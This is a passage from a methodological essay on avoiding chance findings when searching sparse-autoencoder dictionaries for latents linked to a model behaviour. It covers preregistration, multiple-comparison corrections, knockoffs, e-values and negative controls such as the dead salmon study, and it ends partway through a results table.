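The tries overlap, so the real probability is lower, but readers cannot estimate it from a paper that describes only the successful try.

A precise hypothesis based on earlier work doesn't solve this. Gelman and Loken discuss an experiment by Daryl Bem in which students seemed to foresee where an erotic picture would appear. Bem and his co-authors defended the hypothesis as unambiguous and derived from previous research. Gelman and Loken had no reason to doubt that it came from earlier work, but they pointed out that scores significantly below chance would also have fit the theory, since arousal might interfere with precognition. The invented team could similarly explain a flattery latent that is less active during agreement, for example by saying that the model flatters users mainly to soften a correction.

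Many targeted searches, including He and colleagues' search for refusal latents, also choose their candidates from the whole dictionary. Such a search has many latents to test, and researchers can also redefine the concept they are looking for.

An open-ended search protects better against chance matches, and a targeted search protects better against wrong labels, but only if the team fixed certain choices in advance. For an open-ended search, these are the layer, the pooling and the score, because fixing them makes it possible to count most of the comparisons. For a targeted search, they are the prompts and which latents would count as a success. If the team didn't fix these choices, a reader can't put an error rate on either search.

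*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a statistical framework for interpretability research. The paper acknowledges that researchers can choose the question so that their preferred explanation comes out best. The framework can't prevent this, but it requires them to report the choice, so that readers can treat a short list of permitted explanations as an assumption instead of a finding.

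### A plan for the invented team

The simplest protection is to write down the analysis plan before seeing the data that will test it. Depositing the dated plan somewhere public makes it a preregistration. The team has already examined its 100 conversations, so it can't use them as a fresh test, but it can use them as a pilot and plan a new search.

| Item | What the team writes down |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The reply accepts a claim that a reference work shows to be false. Two people sort the replies without seeing any activations. |
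| Prompts | 1,000 new conversations for choosing candidates and 400 for testing them, half of each with the behaviour. Every conversation uses a different claim. |
| Search | The middle layer, the dictionary of one million latents, and the mean activation over the reply |
| Score | Cohen's d, with higher activation in the agreeing conversations |
| Smallest effect of interest | d = 0.5 |
| Candidates | The 20 latents with the highest d, or fewer if fewer reach 0.5 |
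| Confirming test | A candidate must reach 0.5 on the 400 test conversations. It must also reach 0.5 when the team compares the 200 false agreements among them with 200 replies that agree with a true claim. |
| Failure | No candidate passes both comparisons. The team then reports that it found no latent for agreeing with false claims. |

The smallest effect of interest is the weakest association worth following up. If activations are normally distributed, a latent with a d of 0.5 is more active in an agreeing conversation than in a correcting one about 64% of the time, and the team may decide that anything weaker is useless. The smallest effect of interest also has to be larger than chance can produce. The strongest chance correlation in 1,000 conversations is about 0.15, which corresponds to a d of about 0.3. In the 400 test conversations, a given null latent has less than a one-in-a-million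 chance of reaching a d of 0.5.

Weaker latents often fail this requirement. A latent with a true d of exactly 0.5 passes the first comparison only half the time, whereas one with a true d of 0.7 passes it about 97% of the time. To find weaker latents reliably, the team would have to lower the threshold and collect more conversations.

The second comparison fixes which near-misses count. Latent B would probably fail it, because the model presumably also writes "You're absolutely right" to users who are right. The team could still mention B as a possible latent for enthusiastic agreement, but couldn't present it as the one they had been looking for. A plan that included an intervention would also have to fix the steering strength.

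Researchers using Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents are also asked to report details that are easy to forget: the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and, if a language model grades the replies, that model's version and instructions. They are also asked for the history of the pilot. Trying 15 wordings before registering the last one may not be wrong, but readers should know about it, since the researcher may have kept that wording because it gave the expected result.

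This matters more for language models than for psychology, because anyone can run a public model and a public dictionary in an afternoon, look at the outcome and register the plan the next morning. Preregistration therefore still relies on trust, although making a false statement about the pilot is a clearer offence than saying nothing about it.

### What happened to preregistered predictions

Preregistration is still unusual in research on the internals of language models. In a few papers from 2026, researchers preregistered their predictions, and many of those predictions failed.

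*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task such as giving the opposite of a word. The paper predicted a range for the result on each of 12 tasks before any model ran. All 12 results were above their range, six slightly and six by a wide margin. Most of these misses just mean that the method worked better than expected, but two are more serious because they were on negative controls, tasks where the method was supposed to fail. For capitalizing a word, the prediction was at most 0.05 and the result was 0.473. Without the written ranges, researchers could easily have presented the capitalization result as another success.

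*Not One Belief* (2026) tested two hypotheses about what happens when a user tries to talk a model out of its answer. The first was that the confidence the model states in words would rise under misleading persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. The second was that a measure taken from the model's activations would predict correct answers better than the stated confidence. Its advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero. The paper reports both hypotheses as failed and labels nearly everything else in it as exploratory.

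The plan for *Before the Choice* (2026) required a classifier trained on a model's activations to beat all four baselines. It beat only one, so the paper reports that its main hypothesis failed. The classifier was right for 2% of the pairs of test cases, while a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice was right for 19.5%. A less strict plan would have allowed the paper to emphasize the baseline that the classifier did beat.

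Requiring every test to succeed also changes how multiple tests affect the error rate. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of how small language models treat unfamiliar words, tests its first hypothesis in nine training set-ups and counts it as confirmed only if all nine results are significant. This rule makes a false positive less likely, whereas accepting any one significant result would make it more likely. The paper openly states that it doesn't correct for having four such hypotheses.

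The example closest to a latent search is *HiPACE* (2026), which uses a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M. It studies absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general one's role. *HiPACE* preregistered a prediction of a negative correlation in a test on 80 groups of nouns, but found a positive one of 0.41. It attributes this to a flaw in the measure and considers the question open under a corrected version. That may be right, but the explanation came after the result, which readers can tell because the original plan is available. The plan also lists its amendments, including a switch to another language model, and the paper states that there were no undeclared reruns.

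Predictions held up better in *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), which trained small models and tracked how they learn and then lose a rule about pronouns. All four predictions about the main set of experiments came true, as did all three scorable predictions about removing the evidence for the rule. Among the other predictions, one failed by 0.008 and another failed because of a single borderline run.

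Li and Sreedhar also allowed for a third outcome, "unscoreable", for when a measurement doesn't meet its own preconditions or an edit to the training data damages unrelated abilities. The invented team could likewise declare the test void if its two readers disagree on more than a tenth of the replies. It would have to set that limit in advance, because otherwise it could declare any disappointing result void.

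*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists every preregistered prediction with its outcome. Where a clear trend misses its threshold, the paper gives both the verdict and the size of the trend. Under a fixed threshold, a result that misses by 0.008 and one that goes in the wrong direction both count as failures, and reporting the size lets readers tell them apart.

These papers are too few and too different to give a general failure rate, and none of them searches a dictionary of a million latents for a behaviour. But they show that researchers who know their models well often predict the results wrongly, which should make readers wary of papers in which every prediction turns out to be right.

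### The case for exploring first

Some researchers think this much formality comes too early for the study of language models. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay from Anthropic's interpretability team, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that researchers in mature sciences can test one hypothesis against another because they know which hypotheses are plausible. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think that researchers who don't yet know whether "features" are the right way to describe a model are in a similar position and learn too little from a single number.

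They also warn that a precise measurement is worthless if it measures the wrong thing. Their team once judged a new way of training dictionaries by summary statistics, which looked promising, and discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they read the latents. The invented team's plan has the same weakness. It would carefully establish whether a latent reaches a d of 0.5, but the result will be of little use if the mean activation over a reply is a poor measure of what the latent does.

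Olah and Jermyn suggest looking for patterns too intricate to be noise or an artifact of the method, instead of using significance tests. Such a pattern remains convincing even if someone has cherry-picked it. For example, when Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, it didn't matter how many uninteresting things he had looked at before.

Latent searches do sometimes find patterns that are hard to explain as coincidence, such as a latent that is active on one bridge in several languages and in both text and pictures. The similar openings of latent B's ten replies are much weaker evidence, because the text itself already has that pattern. Olah and Jermyn raise the same concern about some methods that highlight the important parts of an image, whose results look structured mainly because the image is. They admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative work.

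*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts part of their argument. It exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work aims to generate hypotheses, not test them. An open-ended search that ends with a list of candidates is exempt, but not if the paper reporting it states that latent B represents agreement with false claims.

Exploration may also be less free of expectations than its supporters suggest. Researchers value sparse autoencoders because nobody has to specify in advance what the dictionary should contain, but they usually have some idea of what a good result would look like. If the latents disappoint them, they change the layer, the width or the training data and try again, and they stop when the results look right. This is an informal kind of supervision. The final dictionary may confirm the researchers' expectations partly because those expectations guided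 its selection, and a paper that describes only the last attempt omits this selection process.

Despite their criticism, Gelman and Loken partly agree with Olah and Jermyn. They write that preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, because they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend running an open-ended experiment to find the hypothesis, then a second one with a fixed plan to test it.

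Their example of good practice is a study by Nosek, Spies and Motyl on perception and political attitudes. The first experiment found a large and significant effect. Instead of publishing it, the researchers collected a large new sample and repeated the analysis with every decision fixed. Judging by the first result, they had a better than 99% chance of finding the effect again, but the second experiment gave a p-value of 0.59. A team studying a language model can run the same kind of check with only new prompts, without recruiting participants.

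## Screening the dictionary with a controlled error rate

A team that has fixed its analysis in advance knows how many tests it will run, so it can choose a threshold that keeps false positives rare across all of them. Some procedures control the family-wise error rate and others control the false discovery rate, and they make different assumptions about the latents. The invented team can try any of them on its 1,000 planned conversations, half of which show the behaviour.

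### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a family-wise error rate of 5% over a million latents, the p-value threshold is 0.05/1,000,000, or $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Each null latent passes with at most that probability, so the probability that at least one null latent passes can't exceed the sum of a million such probabilities, which is 5%. This bound holds however strongly the latents depend on each other, as long as each individual p-value is correct.

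With the team's original 100 conversations, a latent must correlate with agreement at about 0.50 to pass the screen. Latents A and B, at 0.29 and 0.33, are far below that. With 1,000 conversations, the required correlation falls to 0.17, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.34. A latent with a true d of 0.5 would then pass more than 99% of the time, but one with a true d of 0.3 would pass only about 27% of the time.

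Latents that are rarely active may be unable to pass. A latent active in ten of 100 conversations can't get a p-value lower than latent B's 0.0006. Even a latent active only in agreeing conversations has to be active in at least 24 of the 1,000 to get below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The team can therefore drop every latent active in fewer than 24 conversations across both groups, which leaves fewer tests to correct for.

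Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction with slightly looser thresholds. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In a dictionary of a million latents, the difference between the two methods is negligible.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) applied Holm's method to a dictionary of 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small. The model had to complete 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". It failed on 61 of them, and 146 latents passed the test for an association with failure. The strongest had a d of 2.93 and the label "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object was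 "the keys" instead of a drink. The model failed on 93.3% of those prompts and on 7.5% of the rest.

The association in these 300 prompts is certainly not due to chance. But the prompts contain only eight different objects, so if failures are associated with one of them, a latent that tracks a single object has a one in eight chance of tracking that one. The reported p-value, below $10^{-10}$ even after the correction, was calculated as if 45 prompts with the same object were 45 independent observations, so it is far too small as evidence about failures in general. No correction for the number of latents can fix this problem.

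### Benjamini-Hochberg

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate. A team chooses an acceptable rate $q$, such as 10%, and sorts its $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q$$

and declares the first $k$ latents discoveries. The more latents have small p-values, the looser the threshold becomes, because a longer list can contain more false positives without exceeding the same share.

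Suppose 200 of the team's million latents are so strongly associated with agreement that their p-values are practically zero. If the list ends up with $k$ latents, the threshold is $0.1k/1{,}000{,}000$, and about $0.1k$ of the null latents will fall below it by chance. The list then consists of the 200 real latents and $0.1k$ false ones:

$$k = 200 + 0.1k \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 222$$

About 222 latents pass, at a threshold near $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$, and some 22 of them are false.

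Bonferroni would have done better here, because it would have found the same 200 latents, usually with no false positives. Benjamini-Hochberg is useful when the real associations are weaker. If all 200 latents had a true d of 0.3, Bonferroni would find about 55 of them in 1,000 conversations, while Benjamini-Hochberg would find about 140, along with about 16 null latents.

The procedure keeps the false discovery rate below 10% if the tests are independent, or if they depend on each other only in certain positive ways. Nobody can check this condition for a million latents. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version gives the same guarantee under any dependence, but it divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}$, which is about 14.4 for a million tests. The team would therefore have to run the procedure at 0.7% to guarantee a false discovery rate below 10%.

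Guo and colleagues applied Benjamini-Hochberg separately to each of their eleven tasks. For the task about the language spoken in Turkey, 39 latents passed, including the top-ranked one, which had almost no effect on the answer. The procedure also works with p-values from interventions. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies it to the effects of ablating latents that are active on only one token in the model's vocabulary.

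### The list and the latents an author picks from it

Suppose the team gets its 222 latents and writes a paper about five of them. The false discovery rate applies to the whole list, where about one latent in ten is a false discovery, so the proportion among those five could be different.

If the team picked the five at random, the probability that at least one was false would be 41%. But authors don't pick at random, and they might prefer latents that surprise them. Null latents are likely to be surprising because they can be about anything, whereas most of the 200 real latents might concern flattery, apologies and other things one would expect to go with agreement. If 20 of the real latents and 20 of the 22 false ones look surprising, half of the surprising latents are false. A team that picks five of these 40 has a 98% chance of including at least one false discovery.

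Picking the five smallest p-values would be much safer in this example, because the real latents have p-values near zero while the false ones have p-values spread evenly up to the threshold. It would be less safe if the real associations were weak.

A family-wise guarantee still holds when a reader picks out only some of the latents on the list. If the whole list has a 95% chance of containing no false positive, any five latents from it have at least the same chance, however they were chosen. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose Holm over Benjamini-Hochberg for a similar reason. They planned to compare each significant latent with its label by hand, so they preferred a stricter error rate for the individual latent to a longer list.

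A family-wise guarantee doesn't show which latent is strongest. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated their prompts with five different random seeds, the "cryptographic keys" latent ranked first in only one run. In the original run, the ten strongest latents had d values between 2.66 and 2.93, so a small change in the prompts could easily reorder them.

### Shuffling the labels

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible dependence between latents, and this makes it stricter than necessary when many latents are near-copies. A team can instead measure how strong the best chance match is in its own data:

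1. Compute the score of every latent, as in the real search.
2. Shuffle the agreement labels among the 1,000 conversations, but keep each conversation's activations together.
3. Compute all the scores again and record only the largest.
4. Repeat the shuffling 999 times.
5. Declare a latent a discovery if its real score is higher than 95% of the recorded maxima.

Shuffling breaks any connection between the activations and the behaviour, so every recorded maximum is due to chance. Each conversation keeps its activations, so two latents that are always active together stay together in every shuffle and count as one. If the million latents were 100,000 groups of ten identical copies, the threshold would correspond to a p-value of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ instead of $5 \times 10^{-8}$, and the required d would fall from 0.34 to about 0.31.

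The gain is modest, but shuffling also has the advantage of using the actual activations, whatever their distribution. A standard formula for a p-value near $5 \times 10^{-8}$ relies on the far tail of a bell curve, and the activations of a latent that is usually zero don't follow one.

Recording the maximum also saves computation. To estimate a p-value for each latent separately and then apply Bonferroni, the team would need at least 20 million shuffles to get below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. The maximum already accounts for the million tests, so 999 shuffles are enough. They take about a trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do quickly.

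The team can extend the procedure to its other choices. If it plans to pick the best of 12 dictionaries and three ways of pooling, it can try all 36 combinations in every shuffle and record the best score overall. The threshold then accounts for these choices too, as long as the team listed them all beforehand.

The method assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if no latent had anything to do with the behaviour. If the team wrote its conversations in pairs, one with a false claim and one with the claim corrected, it can swap labels only within a pair. If it made 100 prompts from each of ten templates, and all the prompts from a template have the same label, it has to shuffle the labels by template rather than by prompt. The scores also need to be on a common scale, because with a plain difference of means, the few latents with the largest activations would determine every maximum.

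Shuffling only rules out chance. The "cryptographic keys" latent would pass easily, because a shuffle breaks the link between keys and failure along with all the others. (Searching a network with random weights, another common control, tests whether the latents reflect anything the model has learned.)

Carlson uses a closely related method. He draws a random number for each text, multiplies the text's deviation from the average on every latent by that number instead of shuffling, and records the largest resulting score. He applied this to 1,033 answers from a survey experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues. Participants saw a tweet by someone who had joined a campaign against defunding the police, and explained why they thought this person had joined. In one version of the tweet, the person said they had read an article about the subject before joining.

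Of 12,005 latents, two passed at a family-wise error rate of 5%. Both had labels about news articles, a pattern the original study had already found by counting phrases. Carlson therefore relaxed the criterion to allow a 5% probability of five or more false positives. This added more informative latents, such as one for mentions of a prestigious author or institution. The weaker guarantee has the same drawback as the false discovery rate, since the latents that a reader finds most interesting may include up to four false positives.

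### Knockoffs

The procedures so far test one latent at a time, so ten near-copies of a real latent will all pass. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) describes the knockoff method, which tests whether a latent improves a prediction that already uses all the others.

The team first generates an artificial counterpart, or knockoff, for each latent. Exchanging any latent with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the values unchanged. The knockoffs therefore have the same correlations with the other latents as the originals do, but the team generates them without looking at the agreement labels, so they add no information about the behaviour. It then trains a classifier to predict agreement from latents and knockoffs together, and compares the weights $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ that the classifier gives to each latent and its knockoff:

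$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a latent is null, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with $W_j \le -t$ is therefore an estimate of how many null latents have $W_j \ge t$. The team looks for the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and declares all latents with $W_j \ge t$ discoveries. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$ for any sample size and any dependence between latents. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method at a rate of 10% finds either at least ten latents or none.

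Here, unlike in the other procedures, a latent is null if it adds no information about the behaviour beyond what the other latents provide. Two exact copies are therefore both null, even if they match the behaviour perfectly. This suits a team that wants distinct signals, but the team could miss a concept that the dictionary represents several times.

The more flexible Model-X version makes no assumption about how the behaviour depends on the latents, but it requires the team to know the joint distribution of the latents. For a million latents, the covariance table alone would have about 500 billion different entries.

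### A knockoff search for sentiment

Enkhbayar applied Model-X knockoffs to 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews that people labeled positive or negative. To keep the covariances manageable, he reduced the Pythia-70M dictionary to its 512 most active latents. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 of them. He concluded that about 25% of the latents he examined carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations.

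The 10% false discovery rate depends on how well the knockoffs imitate real latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a multivariate Gaussian distribution with the same covariances as the activations. But one of his top latents is active on only 5.2% of the sentences and zero on the rest, while its Gaussian knockoff has a different value on practically every sentence and is often negative. Exchanging the two would be easy to detect, which violates the method's central condition. The sign of $W_j$ for a null latent is then no longer equally likely to be positive or negative, and the true rate could be higher or lower than 10%. Enkhbayar's abstract mentions the Gaussian stand-in, but he also claims that his approach does not assume normality.

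Knockoffs are generated randomly, so a different seed produces different knockoffs. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) points out that several runs on the same data can select different sets. Enkhbayar reports a single run, with seed 2025, so we can't tell how many of the 129 latents a second run would select again.

Enkhbayar also cites a classifier's accuracy of 77.4% as evidence that the latents carry real information, but he measured it on the sentences he used to train the classifier. He describes the classifier once as using only the 129 selected latents and once as using all 512 latents with their knockoffs. The difference matters because an ordinary linear classifier trained on 4,096 random labels would get about 72% of them right with 1,024 columns of pure noise, but about 57% with 129. Enkhbayar's classifier penalizes large weights, which lowers these figures, but accuracy on new sentences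 would have been far more informative.

Enkhbayar also reports that selected and rejected latents are clearly separate, with a Cohen's d of 1.79 between their values of $W_j$. But Enkhbayar selected the latents by $W_j$, so the two groups had to differ in it. For numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the d between the highest quarter and the rest would be about 2.5.

The conclusion about the other 75% doesn't follow from the method. A latent may miss the threshold because its association is weak, or because another latent carries the same information. In the reported values, 332 of the 512 latents had a positive $W_j$ and 180 didn't. A null latent is as likely to be negative as positive, so at most about 360 of the latents should be null, which leaves at least 150 real ones. By the method's own error estimate, only about 117 of the 129 selected latents should be real. So about 35 of the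 rejected latents probably carry information about sentiment.

In the knockoff method, a null latent is equally likely to get a positive or a negative value, and the latents with strongly negative values are null latents that happened to get negative ones. The method has to count them to estimate how many other null latents got positive values, though Enkhbayar also describes them as misleading.

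Despite these problems, many of the 129 latents are probably related to sentiment. $W_j$ was 0.158 or higher for 129 latents and −0.158 or lower for at most 11. Such a large imbalance would be surprising if the latents carried no information about sentiment, unless it arose because the knockoffs imitated the latents poorly. Repeating the analysis with more realistic knockoffs and several seeds could settle this.

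### E-values

A p-value is valid only if the researcher decided in advance when to stop collecting data. An e-value doesn't have this restriction. It is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against the hypothesis. The probability that an e-value reaches 20 under the null hypothesis is at most 1/20, so an e-value of 20 is about as convincing as a p-value of 0.05.

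A simple e-value for an ablation could work like a series of bets. For each prompt, a researcher ablates the latent being tested and, separately, a comparison latent, and checks which ablation does more damage to the right answer. Under the null hypothesis, the tested latent has no special role and each outcome is equally likely. The researcher starts with one unit of capital and always stakes half of the current capital on the tested latent, so a win multiplies the capital by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected capital stays at 1, no matter when the researcher stops. If the tested latent wins 80% of the time, the capital typically exceeds 290 after about 31 prompts.

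The e-BH procedure extends this to many latents. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{m}{qk}$$

and declares the first $k$ latents discoveries. If the list has $k$ latents, each null latent on it adds $1/k$ to the share of false discoveries. Its e-value is at least $m/(qk)$, so $1/k$ is at most $q/m$ times that e-value. Null e-values average at most 1, and there are at most $m$ of them, so the expected share is at most $q$. Nothing in this argument depends on how the latents are related.

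In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (ICML 2026), Khera used e-BH to test whether latents are causally necessary, building the e-values from pairs of runs with and without an ablation. On GPT-2 small and the same kind of sentences about John and Mary, the procedure selected six of 89 candidates at a false discovery rate of 5%. Each of the six needed an e-value of at least 297. Five have published interpretations that fit the structure of the task.

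Model-X knockoffs with a Gaussian fit found none of the 89 on the same data. This may be weak evidence about which method is better, since knockoffs test for an association and Khera's e-values test for the effect of an ablation. The threshold may also be a simpler explanation. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the threshold that Enkhbayar used requires at least 20 discoveries, so if Khera used it too, knockoffs could not have returned a list of six.

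On a synthetic task with a known right answer, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries in any of ten runs. This is consistent with the guarantee, but ten runs are too few to test it precisely, since a procedure that made false discoveries in a quarter of all runs would still have a 6% chance of making none in ten. e-BH may also be more cautious than the 5% limit requires, in which case it probably misses some real latents.

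Simmons and colleagues found that testing after every new observation inflates the false positive rate, and e-values avoid this problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops similar methods for interventions on language models, because researchers may monitor an evaluation while it runs or steer it towards suspected failures.

But ablation requires a separate model run for each latent on each prompt, whereas a single run gives the activations of all latents. To select 200 of a million latents at a 10% false discovery rate, e-BH requires e-values of at least 50,000. In the betting example, reaching that value takes about 58 prompts per latent, or 58 million pairs of ablations for the whole dictionary. Khera's approach is therefore better suited to a short list of candidates.

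### When almost every latent passes

All these procedures test whether a latent's association with agreement is exactly zero. Few latents are likely to have no association at all, so nearly all of them will pass the screen if the team collects enough conversations.

Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, use dictionaries to find out what a treatment changes in an experiment, for example in videos of ants. In one simulation, the treatment affected a single latent, and all the others responded to that change at one hundredth of its strength. As the number of samples $n$ increased, every latent became significant, even with a Bonferroni correction. Mencattini and colleagues call this a paradox and prove that it must happen. The test statistic of a latent that responds to the treatment grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while the Bonferroni cutoff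 for $m$ latents is roughly $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, which doesn't depend on $n$.

Suppose the true d values of the team's million latents follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Hardly any latent then has a d above 0.25 or below −0.25, and none would be useful to the team.

| Conversations | Observed d needed to pass a test against 0 | Latents that pass | Observed d needed to pass a test against 0.5 |
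|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.34 | about 15 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | about 24,000 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.034 | about 250,000 | 0.53 |

The third column counts latents that pass Bonferroni in the test against zero. Practically all of them have a real association, so the procedure makes almost no errors, but the list is still useless.

The last column shows the remedy, which is to test against the smallest effect of interest. The team's plan sets this at a d of 0.5. The null hypothesis is now that a latent's true d is 0.5 or less, and the team calculates the p-value as the probability of the observed d, or a larger one, if the true value were exactly 0.5. With $n$ conversations split equally between the groups, the observed $d$ varies around a true value of $\delta$ with a standard deviation of about

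$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{n} + \frac{\delta^2}{2n}}$$

or 0.064 for 1,000 conversations. The Bonferroni threshold is about 5.33 standard deviations above the null value, which is where the 0.84 comes from. None of the million weak latents in the example would reach it, whatever the sample size.

This test needs more data. A latent with a true d of 0.7 passes less than 2% of the time with 1,000 conversations, but almost always with 10,000. Additional conversations make it easier to tell whether a latent is above or below the limit, whereas in a test against zero they eventually fill the list with trivial latents.

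The plan's simpler rule only requires the observed d to reach 0.5. Some latents that pass will have a true d slightly below 0.5. But if a latent's observed d is 0.5 over 1,000 conversations, the team can conclude, even after a Bonferroni correction, that its true d is above about 0.16. That seems sufficient for choosing candidates, though it doesn't justify claiming that a latent's true d is at least 0.5.

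Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg all work with the new p-values. Shuffling doesn't, because it creates data in which every association is zero, and the team would need data in which every association is 0.5. Carlson's method is easier to adapt. It tests whether an average is above zero, so the team can first subtract the smallest interesting difference, say ten percentage points.

Mencattini and colleagues instead propose selecting the latent with the largest significant effect, splitting the data by whether that latent is active, and testing the remaining latents within each part. Latents whose association came only from their correlation with the first one lose that association and drop out. The procedure repeats until no remaining latent is significant. It would remove many near-copies from the team's list, but it relies on the strongest latent being the right one. If latent B is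 selected first but actually responds to an enthusiastic opening, the procedure might discard a weaker latent for the false claim itself as a near-copy of B.

The sparsity of a dictionary also helps limit weak associations. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) compares sparse activations with the values that an autoencoder computes before it sets the weaker ones to zero. These dense values are all projections of the same vector, so they share some of its associations. A method that controls the family-wise error rate selected about 600 of them on average, few of which were correct.

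### Choosing a procedure

A targeted search that tests a few latents needs only a Bonferroni or Holm correction. For the 20 combinations of sentences and latents in the flattery example, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0025, which a latent with a moderate effect can easily meet with a few hundred conversations. The team must count all 20 combinations, including those it abandoned.

In an open-ended search, the choice of error rate depends mainly on how the team will use the list. If it plans to describe a few latents in a paper, it should control the family-wise error rate, preferably by shuffling the labels, because family-wise control holds for any selection from the list. If every latent on the list goes on to another test, Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice. Twenty-two false candidates would then lead to only 22 unnecessary tests, while a stricter threshold could permanently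 exclude many real latents.

Knockoffs are worth the effort when a team has a few hundred latents and wants to know which of them contribute information that the others don't. The method needs a better model of sparse activations than a Gaussian, however. E-values suit a short list of candidates and resource-intensive interventions, where stopping early saves the most work.

The invented team may not need any of these corrections for its main search, at least for latents with roughly bell-shaped activations, because its smallest effect of interest, a d of 0.5, is already above the 0.34 needed to pass Bonferroni. Correction matters more for a behaviour so rare that the team finds only 50 examples. Even with 5,000 conversations for comparison, a latent would then need an observed d of about 0.76 to pass Bonferroni, so chance could produce matches well above 0.5.

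## Running the search where the answer is known

A team can check its whole search by running it on a case where it already knows the right answer. This includes the later steps that a correction for multiple tests doesn't cover, in which someone reads the texts behind a latent, writes a label and decides that the latent explains the behaviour.

In a negative control, no true finding is possible, so anything the search returns is an error. For example, the invented team could assign each of its 1,000 conversations to the agreeing or correcting group by coin toss, and then proceed as usual. A search that keeps the 20 highest-ranked latents will still return 20, the best with a d of about 0.3, and a language model will write a label for each. One label might be "confident statements about famous buildings", and a researcher looking for a cause of agreement could easily think they had found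 one.

To measure how strong this temptation is, the team can mix the 20 labels from the control with the 20 from the real search and ask a colleague, who doesn't know which are which, to mark those that could explain agreement. If the colleague marks 12 of the real labels and 10 of the control labels, a plausible label is very weak evidence.

The labels from the control may still be accurate. A latent for famous buildings responds to famous buildings whether or not it is related to agreement, so a null latent can get a perfect label score.

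### The dead salmon

The best-known negative control is a 2009 neuroscience study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Software then tested each small cube of the scanned volume for a signal that changed with the photographs. Several clusters in the salmon passed the test without a correction for multiple comparisons, but none passed with one.

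Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *Go Figure* that people often cite the dead fish study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, although its message was only that researchers should correct for multiple comparisons. They blame the study's single figure, which shows the clusters before correction, while only the text mentions that the clusters disappeared afterward. Because the original data no longer exist, they scanned a second dead fish in front of a flashing checkerboard and again found clusters before correction and none after.

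They also warn that a cluster of noise can survive a correction. Their images of the second fish therefore include the signals below the threshold, which are scattered without regard to the fish's anatomy. Anyone who sees this background would distrust a cluster that happened to pass the threshold.

### A language model that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model from Google, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The paper runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the random model and averages the activations over each sentence. It then correlates the main directions of variation in every layer with whether the review was positive or negative. Some of these correlations have a p-value below 0.05, although the random model has learned nothing about sentiment or language.

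The paper calls this the easy case. It deliberately omits the correction and says the correlations would probably not survive Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. For example, a probe (a simple classifier) trained on the random model's activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing. This is probably because a random network still turns each word into a fixed but arbitrary vector, so the average over a sentence depends on whether it contains "awful" or "wonderful".

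To deal with such cases, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. A researcher computes a statistic $T$ for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, then randomizes the weights $B$ times and repeats the whole analysis each time. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If training had made no difference, the trained network and the $B$ random ones would be $B+1$ draws from the same distribution, each equally likely to have the highest accuracy. The trained network would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$, which is therefore the lowest possible p-value. This minimum is 0.05 with 19 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Without the added 1, a researcher whose trained network beat all the others would report a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

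The paper ran this test on three tasks, each time with 100 random networks:

| Task | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|
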